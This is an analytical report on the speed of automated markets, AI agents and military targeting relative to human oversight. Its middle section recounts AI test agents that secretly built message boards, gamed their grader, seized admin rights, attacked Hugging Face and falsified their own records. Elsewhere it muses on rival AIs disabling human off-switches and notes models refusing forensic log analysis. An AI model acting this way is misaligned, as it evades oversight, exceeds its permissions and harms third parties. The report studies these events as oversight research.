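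Officials would have more reason to be suspicious in a conflict between A and B. The Cold War false alarms came from accidents, and checking a second kind of sensor usually exposed them. After June 1980, the Senate investigators worried that an enemy might deliberately feed stray data into the warning system to confuse the people who relied on it. A and B could probably do this far better than any enemy of that time. To act within minutes, officials would need at least two independent sources that neither system could alter, such as electricity meters that people read at the substations and heat measurements from satellites that people still control.

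## Observation of automated markets: crashes that end before people understand them

Computer programs do much of the trading on stock and futures exchanges, and they compete largely on speed. An exchange keeps a list of offers to buy and sell, called the order book, and fills the best-priced offers first. If two offers have the same price, the earlier one trades first, even if it arrived only a millionth of a second sooner. When news moves a price, a fast program can also buy from slower traders before they withdraw offers at the old price. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) mentions a $300 million transatlantic cable meant to save five milliseconds. People write these programs and can switch them off, but they cannot follow the individual trades.

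### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

By 2:30 p.m. on 6 May 2010, worries about European government debt had pushed US share prices down by about 2.5%, and many traders were holding back. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the official account of what followed. By then, offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had dropped from $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

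At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program set sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The sale took about twenty minutes, while an earlier one of similar size, done partly by hand, had taken the company five hours.

Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs trade constantly but hold very little for long. Between 2:41 and 2:44, they sold about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they had accumulated, and the price fell by about 3%. They also traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those minutes, and the fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

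At 2:45:13, the high-frequency programs began rapidly trading contracts with each other, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. In about fifteen seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7%, and offers to buy shrank to $58 million.

At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, as it does when the next trades would set off a chain of automatic sell orders and push the price outside a set range. The price steadied after trading resumed. By 3:08 it had almost fully recovered, although the fund's program kept selling until 2:51.

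Individual stocks had a separate crisis, which lasted until about 3 p.m. Many firms' trading systems shut down automatically, and their staff had to decide whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether a catastrophe had happened that they had not yet heard about. Some switched to trading by hand but could handle only a few stocks. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed.

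The E-mini's fall and recovery took 36 minutes. Twelve days later, two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), were still working with several hypotheses and could not completely rule out hacking. CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) attributes part of the delay to trading data that firms and exchanges did not record in a standard form. The regulators published their full findings on 30 September, 147 days after the crash, according to CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

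The five-second pause did not require anyone to diagnose the crash. The software would have stopped trading in the same way if a hacker or a typing error had caused it. It is less certain that the pause caused the recovery, since lower prices were also attracting buyers and many individual shares kept falling after 2:45. Still, *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) recommended using such pauses more often.

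### The dispute over what caused it

The regulators blamed the large sale and the way other programs reacted to it. News reports identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, which disagreed. In FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the company points out that the E-mini rallied during its trade. Themis Trading, a brokerage, says the fund sold 40,000 of its contracts after the price had begun to recover, and blames the high-frequency traders instead. Nanex, a market data company, concluded that a flood of quotes had delayed price data and started a feedback loop.

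Kirilenko and colleagues had confidential records of every E-mini trade that day. They conclude that high-frequency traders, who held only 16 of more than 15,000 accounts, made the crash worse but did not cause it. These traders took the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could. While prices were falling, they managed their holdings much as they had on the three previous days, so someone watching only those holdings could not have told which day the market crashed. People monitoring A and B could also miss a crisis if they checked only whether each system was behaving as usual.

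In 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in London, with contributing to it. They alleged that he had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing deceptive orders. Economists still disagree about how much his orders mattered.

### Knight Capital and the Treasury market

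| Event | Length | What people did meanwhile | Official findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | 36 minutes | Some firms stopped trading or traded by hand | After 147 days |
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | 45 minutes | Staff looked for the fault and made it worse | After 441 days |
| US Treasury market, 15 October 2014 | 12 minutes | Some traders switched to manual trading, and some dealers withdrew offers | After 271 days, with no single cause |

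Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in a software update. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. On that server, customer orders activated an old program that no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept buying and selling. It made more than 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

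Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the fault, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up and could not quickly tell where it came from. Technicians searched for the cause while the servers stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old program on those as well.

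Knight's staff noticed the problem early but had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. If someone had been allowed to disconnect the servers before finding the cause, the firm would probably have avoided most of the loss. Officials would face a harder decision with A, because cutting its power by mistake could start a fight, whereas a false alarm would have cost Knight only some missed business.

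The swing in the Treasury market is harder to explain. At 9:33 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds was 2.02%. It fell to 1.86% in about six minutes and was back at 1.99% five minutes later. The only notable news had come an hour earlier, when retail sales figures were slightly worse than expected. Over the whole day, the yield's range was 0.37 percentage points. Its daily range had been wider only three times since 1998, each time after a major policy announcement.

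*The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a joint report by the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC, describes how some traders turned off their automatic quotes and dealt by hand or by voice. Bank dealers briefly stopped offering bonds for sale, while high-speed trading firms offered smaller amounts but kept trading. The price reversed around the time some large sell orders became visible to other traders, though few of those orders were filled.

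The agencies also found that about 15% of trading in ten-year bonds during the first half of the swing consisted of firms trading with themselves, perhaps because separate programs at the same firm traded with each other. Outsiders watching A and B could similarly mistake two parts of the same system working at cross purposes for a dispute between two AI systems. Such an internal conflict would be much less useful to humans.

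### Price swings shorter than 1.5 seconds

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, an early version of a paper they published in 2013, looked for much shorter events. They counted a crash when a share price fell at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. Spikes were rises that met the same criteria. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes between January 2006 and February 2011 (dates from Gizmodo's *A new digital world is emerging that's too fast for us*), or about 14 per trading day across the whole market.

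Shorter events were much more common, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as 900 to 1,000. The sizes of events longer than a second followed a power law, a pattern common in financial data in which large moves become rarer at a steady proportional rate. When Johnson and colleagues added shorter events, the power law no longer fit, starting at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. Johnson and colleagues concluded that below this range people drop out of the market and only machines trade.

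Their explanation is crowding. In their model, each trader looks at the last m price moves and chooses among 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. If 1,000 traders remember ten moves, there are 2,048 strategies and few traders act alike. But very fast programs have to be simple. If they remember only three moves, there are 16 strategies with more than 60 traders on each, on average, and traders who share a strategy tend to buy or sell together. The typical price swing grows roughly with the square root of the number of traders when there are more strategies than traders, but in a crowded market, doubling the number of traders doubles the swing.

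In *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), Johnson calls these groups "cyber mobs" and suggests the idea may help with cyberattacks and cyberwarfare. Thousands of copies of A might behave like such a mob, since they would share most of their strategies.

Golub and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. They examined 5,140 of these events from four volatile months and traced about 68% to a type of order called an intermarket sweep. US rules protect only the best price on each exchange. A trader who sends orders for all those best prices at once can legally send the rest of a large order to a single exchange, even if other exchanges have better offers further down their lists. The price on that exchange jumps and then recovers. One trader, rather than a mob, may therefore cause such an event because the rule is badly designed.

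Johnson and colleagues had noted that spikes were about as common as crashes, and took this as a sign that the events did not simply result from a faulty rule about crashes. But sweep orders can push a price in either direction, so the similar numbers are also consistent with the simpler explanation. Golub and colleagues could not classify about 28% of the events, so crowding may explain some of them. The choice of volatile months could also have affected the results. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr compared different years in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) and found that liquidity, roughly the supply of offers to trade with, plays the dominant role. This fits the flash crash, in which buyers had largely disappeared before the worst fifteen seconds.

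The count is therefore good evidence that automated markets produce many events too short for people to interrupt, but weak evidence of conflict between fast machines, because one order can produce a burst of trades that looks the same.

### AI trading agents

Most of the programs in these events followed rules that people had written. Newer systems can learn their own strategies, and much of the evidence about them comes from simulations. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025) let learning programs trade in a simulated market. The programs learned to compete less aggressively and made higher profits than they would have under competition, without communicating or being told to cooperate. If A and B could settle a dispute in the same way, people who intercepted every message between them would find no negotiation to disrupt.

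Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025) of the Federal Reserve Board repeated classic experiments on herd behaviour with language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information and followed the crowd less than human subjects, which could make some bubbles and crashes less likely. Instructions to maximise profit could still lead them to herd.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI traders might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI could shorten a financial crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. Both are forecasts, but the flash crash has already shown that much simpler programs can produce a crisis of that length.

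### How far a market resembles a conflict between A and B

Trading is an extreme case because it consists almost entirely of messages. In the formula for how much a rivalry speeds up, the share of time spent on steps that no AI can hurry (f) is therefore close to zero. Repairing A's cooling would take much longer, but in the invented case A can also recover by renting capacity from C, which is much more like a trade. If data centres sold spare capacity on an electronic exchange, A might replace what it had lost within seconds, and the officials' window of three and a half days would nearly disappear.

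Such a large purchase would be hard to hide. The fund's sale in 2010 came when few buyers were left, and A would be trying to replace a fifth of its capacity at short notice. Officials could infer from a sudden jump in the price of computing capacity that the shutdown at A's sites was not routine maintenance. A could disguise the purchase by splitting it into small orders, as large traders often do, but this would take longer and extend the window.

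Humans are in a much stronger position in markets than they would be in a world run by A, B and C. The exchange that paused the E-mini owned the machines that matched the orders, and no trader could refuse to stop. Regulators could demand the records afterwards, and have since added longer halts and price limits for individual shares. Nobody would have that authority over A and B, except where they still depended on a power grid or network that people ran. Before fighting, A and B would have good reason to disable any switch that let people cut them off.

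Exchanges can also cancel trades, though they do so sparingly, whereas nobody can undo the damage to A's cooling. After the 2010 flash crash, exchanges let many trades at very poor prices stand, and after Knight's error the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six shares. Prices also recovered within the hour in 2010, so an investor who slept through the crash lost almost nothing. If people slept through a conflict between A and B, one system might have won permanently by the time they woke.

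A few bids were filled at the bottom of the flash crash without anyone deciding to buy that afternoon. Dealers had placed them in advance at a penny a share, only to satisfy a rule requiring them to always quote a price, and had never expected anyone to accept. By placing an order beforehand, a trader can therefore use an opening that lasts seconds, but can also be committed to a trade nobody intended.

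## Observation of AI agents: coordination and cyberattacks faster than detection

Trading programs affect one another mainly through prices. AI agents, which use language models to carry out long tasks, can also write to each other. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing wrote to each other without permission, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to attack anyone. Of the cases observed so far, this is the closest to AI systems forming a large coalition of their own.

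### From the first message to the last alert

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a closed environment, but the agents shared a store of software packages. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an agent used the store to leave the first message on 12 May, a note asking for a file it needed for its task. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board during a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the shared store. On 5 July, responders took the store offline after discovering that agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI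 rebuilt the store and resumed the tests on 7 July.

Agents had a new message board by the next afternoon. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and most of their activity was over by the 13th. OpenAI did not detect the renewed activity until another alert on 19 July. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) dates the break-in to 9 July, but according to OpenAI's log, the agents had by then reached only an outside computer that they later used as a base.

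| From | To | Delay | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message, 12 May | Internal team sees the messages, about 26 May | 2 weeks | Nobody had noticed |
| Internal team sees the messages | OpenAI takes the store offline, 5 July | 40 days | People had noticed but not understood |
| New message board, 8 July | Alert, 19 July | 11 days | Nobody had noticed |
| Alert, 19 July | Staff begin to stop the tests, same day | 5½ hours | – |
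| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents, 20 July | 4 days | People had noticed but not understood |

The longest delay came after people had seen the problem, and it had little to do with the agents' speed. OpenAI owned the machines and could stop the tests at any time. But even in early July, the people in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or why it mattered. Eight of the 40 days followed an alert that responders had already investigated and traced to the right test.

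From 8 to 19 July, OpenAI did not notice the agents, so noticing alone took longer than the ten days that the worked example allows for all four steps of a response. With hindsight, OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company has also sped up its alerts and now expects staff to pause an activity unless they can quickly show that the alert was false.

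The last delay was in OpenAI's discovery that it had caused the attack itself. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found out three days later, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

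Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. For four days after the disclosure, nobody could have said with confidence whose model had carried out the attack. Officials who saw an attack on A's data centres might take at least as long to work out whether B or C was responsible.

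Even the quick response on 19 July was slower than the agents. Less than three hours after the alert, the agents had read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also reports. Agents trying to hide from people might have used those credentials to disable the tool.

### How Hugging Face found the intruders

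The agents broke into Hugging Face early on a Saturday. The company later recovered records of about 17,600 of their actions, beginning with preparations elsewhere on 9 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), 7,677 of them took place that Saturday, about one every 11 seconds. Once the agents could run commands on a single Hugging Face machine, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator control over several groups of machines. Unnamed sources in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) say that a human hacker would have needed weeks for the whole attack.

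Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that looks for related signals in security data with finding the intruders. The disclosure was published on a Thursday and says the company detected the attack "earlier this week", so the detection was probably on Monday 13 July. The agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC that day, after the security team had cut off their access. The agents had been inside for just under 58 hours.

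Part of that time was again lost to a failure to understand what had been detected. Several of Hugging Face's security tools had picked up signs of the attack, but nothing combined them and raised the priority of the alerts. SANS, which trains security staff, notes that each early probe was too minor on its own for anyone to escalate it. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful ones. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

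AI also helped Hugging Face understand the attack by cutting the log analysis from days to hours. The analysis could have started sooner, but the commercial models the company tried first refused to process the attack data because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines, and now advises others to have such a model ready before an emergency. The same advice would apply to governments that expected to rely on an AI adviser during a conflict between A and B, especially if A or B ran the commercial models.

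### Attack and defence speeds across the industry

The best-known figures on the speed of attacks come from two companies that sell security services, CrowdStrike and Google's Mandiant. CrowdStrike, which also advised OpenAI after the incident, measures how long criminals take to move from the first computer they break into to another one. The average fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case in 2025 took 27 seconds. Mandiant reports that when one criminal group broke in and handed its access to another in 2025, the median time between the break-in and the handover was 22 seconds.

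Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, cite the 27 and 22 seconds as evidence that people cannot stop an attack if someone first has to read an alert, evaluate it and cut off access. That is true of the 27 seconds, CrowdStrike's fastest case, but the average would give an attentive defender almost half an hour. The 22 seconds measure a handover between criminals, who often arrange these in advance, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast an intruder spreads through a network.

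Defenders are far slower than intruders. In Mandiant's cases, the median time between a break-in and its discovery was 11 days in 2024 and 14 days in 2025. The 2025 figure is almost 700 times the average time CrowdStrike reports for an intruder to move to a second computer, although the two companies have different clients and neither can count intruders who are never found. By comparison with Mandiant's median, Hugging Face was quick, and OpenAI's 11 days in July were fairly typical.

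If A and B attacked each other's software, people would probably learn of it only when something physical failed, such as the cooling at A's four sites. OpenAI similarly took the shared store offline only after the agents had crashed it, although people had known about the messages for weeks.

### How the agents organised themselves

Three outside researchers went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one works for Redwood Research. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they studied the message board and the records of about 1,300 agents.

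Most of the agents on the board had a task they could not complete. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed came from the 22% that no model had ever solved. The agents first asked each other for help, then looked for a way to trick the automated grader into passing all of them.

Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. After about ten hours, the agent that had started the board was running low on its computing allowance, so it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger allowance. The newcomer became the main coordinator and divided the work among hundreds of agents, many of which delegated parts of it again. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. Some agents specialised as recruiters and persuaded others near the end of their allowance to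 run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing.

The agents soon got in each other's way. To protect shared files and equipment, they named an owner for each, and any agent could veto a plan or ask the others to hold off. This sometimes worked well. When the owner of one shared file stopped responding, another agent announced a countdown, heard no objection and took over, and the owner thanked it after returning. But one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead, and another found that somebody had changed its work after it asked everyone to wait. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name. Within about an hour, agents were using cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message.

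The group changed its main goal just as fast. At around 04:40 on 11 July, an agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face. The share of active agents that took part in the attack then rose from about a fifth to more than 90%, and most had joined by the afternoon. They were trying to learn how the grader worked. When the agents assigned to look for one such connection found nothing, the main coordinator seems to have given up.

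Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but Wijk and colleagues describe only one that refused to take part at all. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none tried to. This gives little reason to hope that a dissenter inside A would warn people of its plans.

The investigators had six days and far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also had to reconstruct when individual actions happened. About 7% of the agents had inserted false entries into their own records, although every case the investigators found was a small test meant to help deceive the grader. The broad account is probably sound, because the messages and the agents' records largely agree, but the details are less certain.

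### Would rivals join forces as quickly?

The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can form a working coalition in hours, and that breaking it up may not stop them for long. OpenAI wiped the first message board when it rebuilt the store on 6 July, and agents had a new one less than three days later. The agent that started the main board did not know there had been others. On 19 July, agents from a different model found material the attackers had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights. If people cut the links between A's copies or between A and C, they should expect to have days rather than months before the systems find another way to communicate.

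There is much less evidence on how coalitions break up. The agents' quarrels ended within minutes or hours, and none split the group. Most of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 on 12 July. This was a day and a half before they lost access, so Hugging Face's defenders did not break up the group. The investigators think some outside process probably shut the agents down. The incident therefore cannot show how long a serious split between AI systems would last.

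The coalition was also unusually easy to form. About 95% of the agents were copies of one model, and the rest came from the same company. They had the same kind of task, and one agent's success did not hurt the others. OpenAI had trained its models to work together in other settings and thinks this encouraged them to do so here. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the group, which a rival for power would have little reason to do. A and C would have to bargain over who got what, and a signature can prove who made a promise but not that they will keep it. Fearon described the same problem in agreements between states.

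Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that poor security was the main cause, because OpenAI had let supposedly isolated agents share a component with network access. This reasonably explains how the agents got out, and better-defended systems would have slowed them down. It explains less about why hundreds of them joined an attack they knew was outside their task. OpenAI calls this the first known case of its kind, so nobody can yet say how typical it is.

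The agents are a better model for the many copies of a single system than for an alliance between rivals. On this evidence, A could put most of its copies to work on the cooling failure by Tuesday afternoon. It would still need C's spare capacity, so the time officials had to act would depend mainly on how long A and C took to agree on terms.

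## Observation of automated warfare: what human approval amounts to at high speed

Nobody approved the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. The US military, by contrast, says that people make the final decision on every strike, even when software has found the target and suggested the weapon. Officials who relied on an AI adviser during a conflict between A and B would make the same promise. Accidents and recent wars show how much control human approval provides when people have only minutes or seconds to decide.

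### Three degrees of autonomy

A warship's air defences can operate in three ways. In the first, called "human in the loop", the computer tracks an approaching aircraft but fires only after an officer approves. In the second, called "human on the loop", the computer fires at anything that meets set criteria, while an officer watches and can stop it. In the third, nobody can intervene once the system is on.

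The same equipment can work in more than one of these ways. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) note in *Beyond Targeting* that Aegis, which defends American warships, and the land-based Patriot system have been able to fire automatically since the 1980s if their operators choose that setting. The setting exists because an attack may leave no time for approval. A missile that skims the sea at 300 metres a second might come over the horizon 25 kilometres away and hit the ship about 80 seconds later. At three times that speed, the crew has less than half a minute. If the crew needs longer than that to spot a mistake and stop the system, the system is in effect acting alone.

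Some weapons are designed to operate without human control. According to Vision of Humanity, a website run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, Russia's V2U attack drones identify targets with an onboard computer and have no link to an operator once in the air.

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator can override it. Software that only recommends targets falls outside that definition, although its users may have just as little time to think.

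### The USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf. At 10:17 a.m., Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's Aegis radar picked it up almost immediately. A crewman looked for it in a list of civilian flights but missed it, partly because it had left 27 minutes late. Another reported a radio code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

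Captain Will Rogers learned of the possible threat at about 10:20. The ship sent radio warnings and got no answer. Crew members called out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, although Aegis correctly showed it climbing. One officer said that it might be an airliner. Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds before he authorized the launch at 10:24. Two missiles destroyed the plane, killing all 290 people on board. Later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel, as O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

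The Navy's investigators concluded that the crew had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected. The system's design may have contributed. According to one later reconstruction, Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a distant American plane that really was descending, so anyone who asked about the old number would have got accurate data about that plane instead of the airliner. The captain of a nearby frigate was watching the same airliner and judged that it was not a threat.

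### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot crews made the opposite mistake during the invasion of Iraq by trusting the system when it was wrong. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery lacked some of the codes it needed to recognise friendly aircraft. It also had no direct link to its headquarters. The crew had about a minute to decide. They trusted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. British investigators found that the crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and that Patriot would probably have corrected its classification if they had waited.

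On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, apparently without realising that the system was set to fire automatically and that the order would therefore lead to a launch.

Flight 655 would probably have survived if the crew that shot it down had believed their computer, while the Tornado would probably have survived if the crew that shot it down had doubted theirs. Telling crews to trust the machine more, or less, would therefore have prevented only one of the accidents. A little more time might have prevented both, but waiting would have been dangerous if the threat had been real.

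### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

Much of the public evidence about Israel's AI targeting comes from six intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and Local Call in 2024. They described Lavender, which at one point flagged as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and the Gospel, which selected buildings. Reviewers often checked only that a person Lavender had flagged was male, according to Vision of Humanity's summary.

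Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, quote one user who spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that pace, one person could approve all 37,000 targets in about 206 hours. But fifty targets a day would take only about 17 minutes, so the software's speed does not by itself explain such short reviews. The user may have had other work, or may have seen no reason to look longer.

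The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. This conflicts with the officers' account of what Lavender did, but the two accounts of the checks could both be true, because officers under pressure can skip checks that the rules require. Outsiders cannot verify the officers' testimony, and the six officers may not be typical.

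Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli military chief of staff, said in 2023 that an AI system had produced 100 new targets a day in Gaza during the 2021 fighting, while analysts had previously produced about 50 a year.

### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, image-recognition models mark a possible target with a yellow box. A user selects the target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. In exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

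| Campaign | Targets struck, by military figures | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza, first 25 days of the war in 2023 | More than 11,000 | About 440 |
| Iran, first 24 hours | More than 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Iran, first 12 days | More than 5,500 | About 460 |
| Iran, first 38 days | More than 13,000 | About 340 |

*AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (The Washington Institute, 2026) cites the 38-day total from US Central Command, which ran the American campaign. Maven could apparently handle far more. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that it could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. Something other than Maven's capacity, such as the supply of aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets, must have limited the number of strikes.

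Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). He said AI could reduce work that used to take hours or days to seconds, but he did not say how long each approval took. One person approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, but many officers shared the work, and analysts had prepared many of the targets long before the war.

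Akita (2026), in *How AI speeds “kill chain” in US attacks on Iran*, reports that the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader took 11 minutes and 23 seconds from locating the target to completing the attack. The figure comes from a think tank linked to the United Arab Emirates, not from either military, and it excludes the 90 minutes of data analysis before the attack.

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, by O'Connor's count. Officials have told reporters that the United States was responsible, but by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. An analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site was no longer military, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst recorded the change in a tool not connected to the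 official target database, which nobody updated.

Unnamed sources disagree about the role of speed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials and others who blame the people who compiled and checked the target list. They say reviewers normally recheck such targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and that AI might well have found the school. Three sources told CNN that the targeting software had warned that the intelligence was out of date and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

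Both explanations could be true, because the original mistake was years old and the last checks failed to catch it. A person who has only seconds to approve a target can do little more than accept what the database contains. Officials preparing to act against A would have a similar problem, since A could move its work to other sites after people had mapped the ones it was using.

Hill and Gerras expect people who cannot keep up to take shortcuts. These may include approving recommendations in batches, accepting them unchecked, or changing the settings so that fewer decisions reach a person. Batch approval moves a person from deciding each case ("in the loop") to supervising the system ("on the loop"), although the official description may stay the same. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned Congress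 in September that human approval may not ensure control. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, cares less about whether a person or a machine decides than about whether anyone checks the results afterwards.

### The "flash war" argument

In all these cases, people could at least decide whether to go to war. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* warns that automated forces might take that decision away by escalating against each other before leaders could intervene, much as trading programs drove down prices in the flash crash of 2010. Each system could respond sensibly to the other's last move and still help start a war that neither government wanted. Commanders with only minutes to respond might simply accept their own system's recommendation.

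United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed* explains how rival AI systems could escalate a crisis without an attack. One side's AI estimates a 70% chance of aggression and puts its forces on alert. The other side's AI interprets the alert as preparation for an attack and puts its own forces on alert, which seems to confirm the first estimate.

Whether the loop gets out of control depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side answers a rise in the other's readiness with a rise r times as large. If r is 0.5, a false alarm fades after a few exchanges. If r is 1.2, the tenth response is about six times as large as the original alarm. At one exchange a day, leaders have ten days to stop the process before it reaches that size, and at one exchange a second they have ten seconds. The escalation happens because r is above 1, and faster exchanges only shorten the time to intervene.

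If the two sides react differently, the alarm grows only if the product of their two rates is above 1, so one cautious side can prevent a flash war. For example, if one side answers at a rate of 1.5 and the other at 0.5, the product is 0.75 and the alarm fades. But if the attack were real, the cautious side would be less prepared. A and B might each refuse to take that risk, and people might then learn of the war only after one side had won.

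### War aims, supplies and political decisions

Wars have not sped up nearly as much as individual strikes. Almost nine months after the attack on Iran began, Iran was still striking American forces in the region, and O'Connor found no conclusive victory in sight. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

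Supplies and planning also take time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the American process for planning air missions still needs 72 hours of lead time, and that artillery units that find targets faster will run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. General Wayne Eyre, Canada's former chief of the defence staff, says that armed forces now adapt to new threats in weeks, rather than the decades they sometimes took in peacetime. Even at that pace, a government has time to act.

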